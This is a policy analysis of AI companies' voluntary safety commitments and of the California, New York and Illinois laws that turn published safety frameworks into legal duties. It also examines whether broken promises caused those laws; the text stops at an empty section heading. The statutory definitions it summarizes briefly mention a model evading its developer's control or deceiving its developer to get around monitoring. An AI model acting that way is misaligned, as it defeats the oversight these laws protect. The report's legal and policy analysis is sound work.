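# Turning Voluntary AI Safety Promises into Law as a Penalty for Breaking Them

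## The promises AI developers made and the argument about punishing lapses by law

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems have publicly promised to test them for serious dangers and to act on what they find. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no statute required them when the companies made them. A lapse is a failure to keep a commitment, whether or not anyone is harmed. Since 2025, several US states have begun writing some of the promised conduct into law, which is known as codification. One interpretation is that these laws are a belated punishment, with legislators making the promises compulsory because developers broke them. If that is right, companies that expect this response have a reason to keep their promises.

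### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, that trains general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capabilities. There is no agreed boundary for what counts as frontier. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and a "large frontier developer" as a company that trains such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

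A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer describes how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

Most frameworks follow the same order. The company describes a route to disaster, such as a novice using the model to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make that route realistic, and tests how close the model is to it. If the model reaches the threshold, the company promises safeguards that restrict what users can get the model to do and tighten security around its weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model. If the safeguards are not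 good enough, the company promises to stop. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards even during development.

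METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the document. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. The company that writes a framework can also change it, and in most cases judges its own compliance.

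### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The first large set of promises came in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

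*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) groups the companies' eight commitments under safety, security and trust. On safety, the companies committed to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. On security, they committed to invest in protecting unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The four commitments on trust cover ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

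Some of these commitments are concrete enough to check, such as publishing a report with a new model. Others would be hard to break at all, such as a general commitment to "advancing AI safety research". Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the July text applied it only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so a company that only caught up with its rivals had no obligations under those clauses.

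The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The plan to make them law was therefore announced on the day the first companies signed, before any of them could have broken a promise.

The second set of promises was more specific. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organizations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would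 be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how the company would keep risks below them. The signers also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

This promise had some visible effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. But six of the sixteen original signers (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute) were missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline. It is arguable whether each absence is a lapse, because the commitments cover only frontier models, and a signer that builds none could say it had nothing to write a framework about.

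Neither set carried a legal sanction of its own. Voluntary measures have no penalties for noncompliance, as Wang and colleagues point out, and nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did under the White House commitments or to tell the public about it. The Seoul signers promised to be accountable, by which they meant assigning roles and resources internally and being open about the results. They could also change their approach as the science developed if they explained the change publicly. A company that ignored its commitments risked embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some goodwill in government.

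In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final form of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it will impose a similar duty from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

### The argument in four premises

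Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, connected the promises to the law while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. The leading companies "have failed to meet voluntary commitments", Bores wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, and for that reason the state needed minimum standards it could enforce. That is a case for regulation. To get from there to a claim about deterrence takes two more steps, and the whole argument then runs as follows:

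1. Developers broke their voluntary commitments.
2. Legislators passed the laws because developers had broken them.
3. The laws are a cost to the developers.
4. A developer that foresees this cost is less likely to break its promises.

If the first three premises are true, the laws are something like a penalty, but it takes the fourth to make them a deterrent. Each premise can be false while the others are true, with one qualification about the first two.

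To assess whether developers kept their promises, Wang and colleagues divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public documentation. Except under the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, so a company could guard its weights well and still score zero.

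*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of the frameworks and concludes that their vague wording makes it hard to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. Companies can also loosen a promise instead of breaking it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Seoul terms allow a developer to do this if it gives its reasons publicly. Such a change is therefore not a lapse in the sense used here, though critics may reasonably object to it.

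However, premise 2, read literally, presupposes premise 1, because nobody can react to a breach that did not happen. A weaker version holds even if premise 1 is false. Legislators can act because they believe that companies broke their word, and a developer who expects this has a reason to avoid even the appearance of a lapse.

Even if developers broke promises, legislators may have passed the laws for other reasons. The official explanations for SB 53 are consistent with this. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), traces the bill to an expert working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The office of Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field and greater accountability.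 That passage does not mention punishment. The close resemblance between the laws and the promises also has a political explanation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the more modest bills, which mirrored industry practice, became law while the most demanding ones failed. If legislators would have codified the promises anyway, a developer could not have avoided the law by keeping its own.

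Even if lapses did cause the laws, the laws may burden developers little, or even help some of them. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law, saying that it would formalize what Anthropic and many other developers already did and would stop competitors from scaling back their safety programs to gain an advantage. A company in that position has no reason to fear codification. Other businesses evidently expected a burden, since the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three more trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. So premise 3 may be true of some developers and false of others, which is a problem for an argument about what deters developers in general.

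The last premise can fail even if the first three are true and every developer dislikes the laws. A law of this kind burdens every company in the industry, including those that kept their promises. A single developer should therefore care about how much its own breach raises the probability that a law passes. If that increase is small, the developer can break its promise, benefit now and later face much the same burden as it would have anyway. Bores's article describes how immediate the benefit can be. One company spends six months on safety testing, its rival spends three and launches first, and in the next round both spend three. A developer under that kind of pressure may foresee the law and still cut its testing.

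### Deterrence before a law passes and after

"Deterrence" here covers two separate questions: whether the threat of a law makes developers keep their promises while those are still voluntary, and whether the law, once it exists, makes them fulfill its duties.

The first concerns what legal scholars call a legislative threat, in which lawmakers may impose a mandate if voluntary conduct falls short. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, described the widespread use of such threats as a form of social control in its own right, in which legislators create incentives for companies to adopt the desired rules themselves. The threat can work even if the law never passes. *Ruling by bullying*, an article on internet governance, similarly observes that regulation can change what companies do because they want to prevent it. This works like a bargain in which companies behave and the legislature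 holds back. For it to work, companies must believe that a law is likely if they misbehave and unlikely if they behave. The 2023 White House text gave them little reason to believe the second part, because it presented binding rules as the next step in either case.

Once a law is enacted, developers face an ordinary legal penalty for breaking it. Under SB 53, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, and only the company that committed it pays. Developers no longer have to guess how their conduct will affect a future vote. A statute could therefore deter breaches even if the threat of it had deterred no one. But the threat could also have been the stronger deterrent, since a company might have feared an unknown future law more than it fears the modest one that passed.

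The two questions need different evidence. If breaches became rarer after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, that would be some evidence that its penalties work, but little evidence that the earlier threat of legislation did. Lapses in 2023 and 2024 bear only on the threat, and they are some evidence against it, since legislation was already under public discussion. Premise 1 is therefore in tension with premise 4, because the more promises developers broke, the less the prospect of a law seems to have restrained them. A defender of the argument can answer that developers would have broken more promises without the threat, or that in 2024 they did not think a law was likely, a view that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may have encouraged. Looking only at laws that passed would also tend to understate how often threats work, because a legislature has less reason to act when a threat succeeds completely.

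Legislators can still threaten a stricter law after enacting one, and companies continue to make promises that go beyond existing law. Anthropic now has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, as well as a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still describes as voluntary. In 2026, the lawmakers behind the California and New York laws and an Illinois law that requires outside safety auditors asked the leading developers for a further promise. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described it as an independently verified agreement to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. The lawmakers added that the pact would not replace government action, so a developer that signs it cannot assume that keeping it will prevent another law.

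## How the state laws turn a published promise into a legal duty

A legislature can codify a safety promise by requiring companies to publish it, requiring them to keep it, or dictating what it must contain. A law can do any of these without the others. If a law required only publication, a company could publish its safety framework and then ignore it, as long as it did not lie about doing so. If the law also required adherence, the company would have to follow whatever framework it had written. But it would not have to run a test it had never promised unless the law dictated the framework's content.

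California, New York and Illinois all require companies to publish safety promises and keep them, but leave nearly all of the content to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, explains why. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public unprotected from serious risks. Because the companies have much of the technical expertise, California trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three laws, John Bailey also considers mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could.

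The drawback is that each company chooses how many legal duties it takes on. A developer with a specific, demanding framework has more of them than a rival with a vague one.

### California's SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The count includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used to refine a model after its first training run. The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers includes the revenue of affiliates but not investment, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not qualify as large.

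Only frontier developers that meet the revenue test, called large frontier developers, need a framework, and only they face the act's civil penalties. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. A model trained with less computation than the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update these definitions, but it has no power under the act to change them itself.

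A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it applies as a result
- how it reviews those safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
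- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The word "approaches" gives companies broad discretion. The list doesn't set a threshold, name a test or specify how safe a model must be before release. A company could arguably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and the bill much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still faces.

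The frameworks also have a narrow subject. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
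- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Several of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 therefore have no counterpart in SB 53, including those on identifying AI-generated audio and images and on researching AI's risks to society. SB 53 leaves commitments on those subjects voluntary.

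The penalty clause covers any failure by a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, even if nobody is harmed. It is less clear which documents count as a framework. The act defines one as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, which could include, for example, both Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

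The act also requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The company can include this information in a system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

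Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

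This prohibition applies to statements in any form, so it can cover promises that a company makes outside its framework. A large developer that falsely tells reporters it tests every model for some catastrophic danger may be liable even if its framework never mentions the test. The prohibition is harder to apply to a promise about the future. If the company meant to keep its word at the time, it has arguably not made a false statement, even if it later changes its mind. The duty to adhere applies even if the company was sincere when it made the promise, so it matters whether the promise is in the framework.

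Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

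A company that skips a promised test has no duty to report that to the state, because a broken promise is not itself a critical safety incident. Even a reported incident may never become public, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Beginning in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information.

The penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. A company commits a violation if it fails to follow its framework, fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report an incident. The act does not explain how to count violations, so if a company promises five tests and runs none, the state might count one violation or five. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A customer, competitor or advocacy group that discovers a broken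 promise can complain to the state but cannot sue under this clause.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law, as first passed, would have set its own safety standard. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes that became law the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that the June version prohibited companies from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company could have followed its own framework exactly and still violated this standard, because the standard did not depend on anything the company had promised.

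The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed that prohibition. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one that copies much of SB 53 word for word. Both laws now have the same definitions of frontier developer and catastrophic risk, the same ten subjects, the same transparency reports and the same prohibition on false statements. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" and consider the convergence more important.

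New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, will require a large frontier developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording may make it harder to comply by publishing only generalities, but it does not require a company to handle any of the subjects well.

New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules to implement the act, and it can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would make AI safer or more transparent. The examples the New York State Senate gave all concern disclosure, such as information about what happened after an incident and a requirement that companies send their frameworks to the office. The office could plausibly write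 a rule on how much detail a framework needs, but a rule on which tests companies must run would be much harder to justify under this wording. California's act gives no agency a comparable power, although the Office of Emergency Services can designate federal rules that companies may follow when they report incidents.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. In New York, a company needs the office's agreement to change the standard three-month schedule for confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, while California requires only written notice.

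To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, large frontier developers will also have to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its contacts and its main owners, and the company must renew it at least every two years. This is not a license, because a company does not need the office's approval of its safety practices to operate. If a company fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, without going to court.

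For the more serious violations, including failing to follow a framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Like California's penalties, these apply only to large frontier developers. The act creates no right for private parties to sue.

California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, while New York's amended RAISE Act has none of its own. SB 53 covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer has violated the act, the developer cannot prevent them from telling the Attorney General or punish them for doing so. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing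 evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law of this kind on July 6, 2026. It requires an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit, and thinks the three laws look like an intentionally coordinated set.

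Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will be familiar to a company that complies in California and New York. It has the same thresholds for coverage and the same ten subjects, and it uses California's wording ("approaches") rather than New York's ("in detail"). Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, registration requirement and penalties match New York's, except that the registration statement must be renewed every year. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The whistleblower protections resemble California's. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the Act but lacks the general rulemaking power that New York gave its office.

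The Illinois law's registration requirement and whistleblower protections take effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer their advanced models in all three states and across the country.

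From 2028, the Illinois act requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main section, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. To keep the auditor independent, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make any payment depend on the results. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can impose security measures such as limiting copying or requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises.

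The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied. If there were material deviations, the auditor must also describe and explain them and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it must send the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General. A company violates the law if it fails to have an audit. An unfavorable report isn't a violation, but it would give the Attorney General a good place to start an investigation.

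The audit checks whether a company kept its promises but does not assess whether they were any good. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A company that kept every promise in a weak framework could therefore publish a clean audit report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
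|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Publish a framework? | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an annual outside audit |
| What must it contain? | Ten subjects, no minimum standards | The same ten; the office can add disclosure rules | The same ten, no minimum standards |
| Changing the framework | New version and reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
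| Reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration and fees | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

A future federal standard could replace some of these duties without Congress overriding the state laws. All three laws let developers satisfy certain state obligations by meeting qualifying federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting, so developers would still have to follow their frameworks. In Illinois, meeting a designated federal standard would count as compliance with the whole act, but the state can designate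 only a standard that also requires independent audits. A developer that chooses the federal route and then fails to meet the standard violates the state law.

### If a company skips a promised test

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test every new frontier model, before release, for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. In June 2028, with a rival about to launch, the company releases a model without running the test, and nobody is hurt.

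Before 2026, this would have been only a lapse, but under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million because the company failed to comply with its own framework. The state does not have to show that the model was dangerous or that the test would have found anything, although both would presumably affect how seriously a court treats the violation.

The company also has to publish its transparency report by the day of the release. If it leaves the test out, anyone who compares the report with the framework can see the omission. If it claims to have run the test, it makes a false statement about its compliance, which is a second violation. Publishing no report is also a violation. The good-faith exception would cover the false statement if the company's executives sincerely and reasonably believed that the test had taken place, but it does not excuse the failure to test.

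A careful reader might not notice the omission, especially if the report is vague or the company has redacted parts of it. California has no inspectors or auditors to look for it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This makes the whistleblower provisions important. Someone on the company's biological testing team would probably know that the test had not happened, and SB 53 protects their right to tell the Attorney General.

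If the Attorney General sues, much will depend on the wording of the promise. A promise to "run this test before every release" is easy to enforce. A company that wrote that it "generally" tests for biological risks, or that it runs "appropriate" evaluations, could argue that it had complied. It might also argue that the model was a minor update rather than a new model, or that another test covered the same danger. If the state wins, it collects a civil penalty. The penalty clause does not provide for an order to withdraw the model or run the missing test, though the act preserves any remedies under other laws.

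In New York the same conduct would violate the same duty, but later violations carry a higher maximum penalty. The act does not specify whether a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a court has ruled on the first one. If no ruling is needed, a company that skipped the test and then lied about it could owe up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the second. Illinois uses similar language. None of the three acts reduces a penalty because another state has already collected one, so the two violations could cost up to $2 million in California and $4 million each in New York and Illinois, for a total of $10 million.

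The company would be most likely to get caught in Illinois. Its next annual audit would have to cover compliance with the framework, and an auditor with access to internal records should be able to tell whether a promised test took place. Skipping a test for biological weapons would very likely count as a material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company would have to publish it and send it to the Attorney General, with redactions. That could still be many months after the release.

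### If the company deletes the promise first

Now suppose that the company is more careful and removes the promise from its framework on June 1, before releasing the model without the test on June 2.

All three laws let companies change their frameworks at any time and require them to review the frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need anyone's permission, and there is no waiting period before the change applies. The acts set no standard for the justification, so a true statement such as "Our competitors have released similar models without this test" would probably be enough.

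On the most natural reading, the company has therefore not broken its framework, because the framework no longer contained the promise on June 2. The company has until July 1, 29 days after the release, to publish the change. Until it does, the public would still see the old framework with the promise in it.

Against this, an Attorney General could argue that the acts require a company to comply with a framework it has published, and until July 1 the old version is the only published one. The company would reply that a 30-day period for publishing a modification makes sense only if the company can modify its framework before publishing the change. The state may have a better argument under the prohibition on misleading statements. A company that leaves a promise on its website after deciding not to keep it, and releases a model in the meantime, is arguably misleading people about how it manages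 catastrophic risk. That argument largely disappears if the company publishes the new version on the day it releases the model.

The order of events also matters. If the company skips the test on June 2 and deletes the promise on June 3, the deletion does not undo the violation. An executive's unwritten decision to drop the test would probably not change the framework, because the acts define a framework as *documented* protocols, so the date on the internal document could decide a dispute.

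The company can drop one test, or replace a specific promise with a vague one, but its framework must still describe how it approaches all ten subjects. A framework that omitted how the company assesses dangerous capabilities would violate the duty to publish a compliant document. In New York, an overly vague promise might also fail the requirement to describe these matters "in detail". The office there could perhaps use its power over reporting and publication to require earlier notice of changes, which would at least let the public object before a release.

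The Illinois audit would make little difference. The auditor would compare the company's conduct with the framework in force at the time and find no broken promise. It could check whether the company published the change and a justification within 30 days, but it has no mandate to judge whether the justification was good.

The state laws still let companies change their safety frameworks, as the Seoul commitments did, but they set a deadline for explaining the change and a penalty for missing it. In California, a company that weakens its framework without saying so now risks a penalty of up to $1 million. If it explains the change publicly by the deadline, it risks only criticism.

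## Whether broken promises caused the laws

The state laws can be a penalty for broken promises only if lawmakers passed them because developers had broken promises. In California, the evidence is mostly against this. Senator Scott Wiener proposed a stricter law before the clearest lapses, and he justified SB 53 mainly by the danger of catastrophe and the need for a level playing field. The evidence in New York is more mixed. One of the RAISE Act's two sponsors accused the leading companies of failing to meet their commitments, but did so in an article published after the legislature had passed the bill.

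### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, about half a year after the first White House commitments and more than three months before the Seoul ones. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the successor bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols before they began training, the ability to shut a model down completely, and an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these requirements. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense. Even for the cheapest model covered, 10% would have been about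 $10 million, ten times the most that California can now seek for a violation of SB 53.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. In the long passages that the committee quotes, he never argues that the companies' voluntary promises were enough. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

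Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to produce the analysis. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on June 17. It recommended more transparency about risks, a system for reporting incidents, whistleblower protections and third-party assessments, but it did not endorse any bill.

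Wiener was already moving SB 53 through the legislature. The state Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28, 2025, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). At that point the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster but did not require anyone to publish a safety framework. Wiener added that requirement in July, three weeks after the working group's report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light". The Assembly passed the expanded bill 45–7 on September 12, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

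New York's RAISE Act was also inspired by SB 1047, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The New York bill's first version dates from March 5, 2025, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The legislature passed the bill on June 12.

### The lapses on the same timeline

Some lapses may be as old as SB 1047, but the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in the companies' record on their White House commitments are mostly cases where public evidence is missing, so they are hard to date. Three episodes from 2025 are easier to date.

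The first came in February 2025, when the Paris summit passed and several Seoul signers had still not published a framework.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish something in time for the summit, but only a draft. It said that it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the framework in August.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in late March 2025. It published the model card, which reports the model's capabilities and test results, about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. The promise had no deadline, and Google called the first release experimental, so the company could argue that it was never late. Critics replied that a safety report is most useful when people start using the model.

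| Date | Legislation | Promises and lapses |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | First White House commitments |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| May 2024 | | Seoul commitments |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| February 2025 | | Several Seoul signers miss the framework deadline; xAI publishes a draft |
| March 2025 | Bores introduces the RAISE Act; the working group publishes its draft | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card |
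| April 2025 | | Google publishes the card |
| May 2025 | California Senate passes an early SB 53 | xAI misses its own deadline |
| June 2025 | New York legislature passes the RAISE Act; the working group publishes its final report | |
| July 2025 | Wiener adds the framework duties to SB 53 | |
| August 2025 | | xAI publishes its framework |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act | |

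None of the three episodes can have caused SB 1047, because Wiener introduced it before the companies made the Seoul promises. The RAISE Act also came before Google's release and xAI's missed deadline in May, but it came a few weeks after some companies missed the Seoul deadline, so its sponsors could have known about that. Only the July amendments to SB 53 came after all three episodes, so all three could have influenced them.

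The bills also got weaker as lapses accumulated, whereas one might expect them to get tougher if lawmakers had been punishing developers. SB 53 began far milder than SB 1047, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that lawmakers had narrowed it again "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for annual audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential. In New York, the version that passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

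This is only moderate evidence, because a bill's severity depends on what a governor will sign and how hard the industry lobbies. The lapses could have pushed lawmakers toward tougher rules while stronger pressures pushed them toward weaker ones.

### The reasons lawmakers gave

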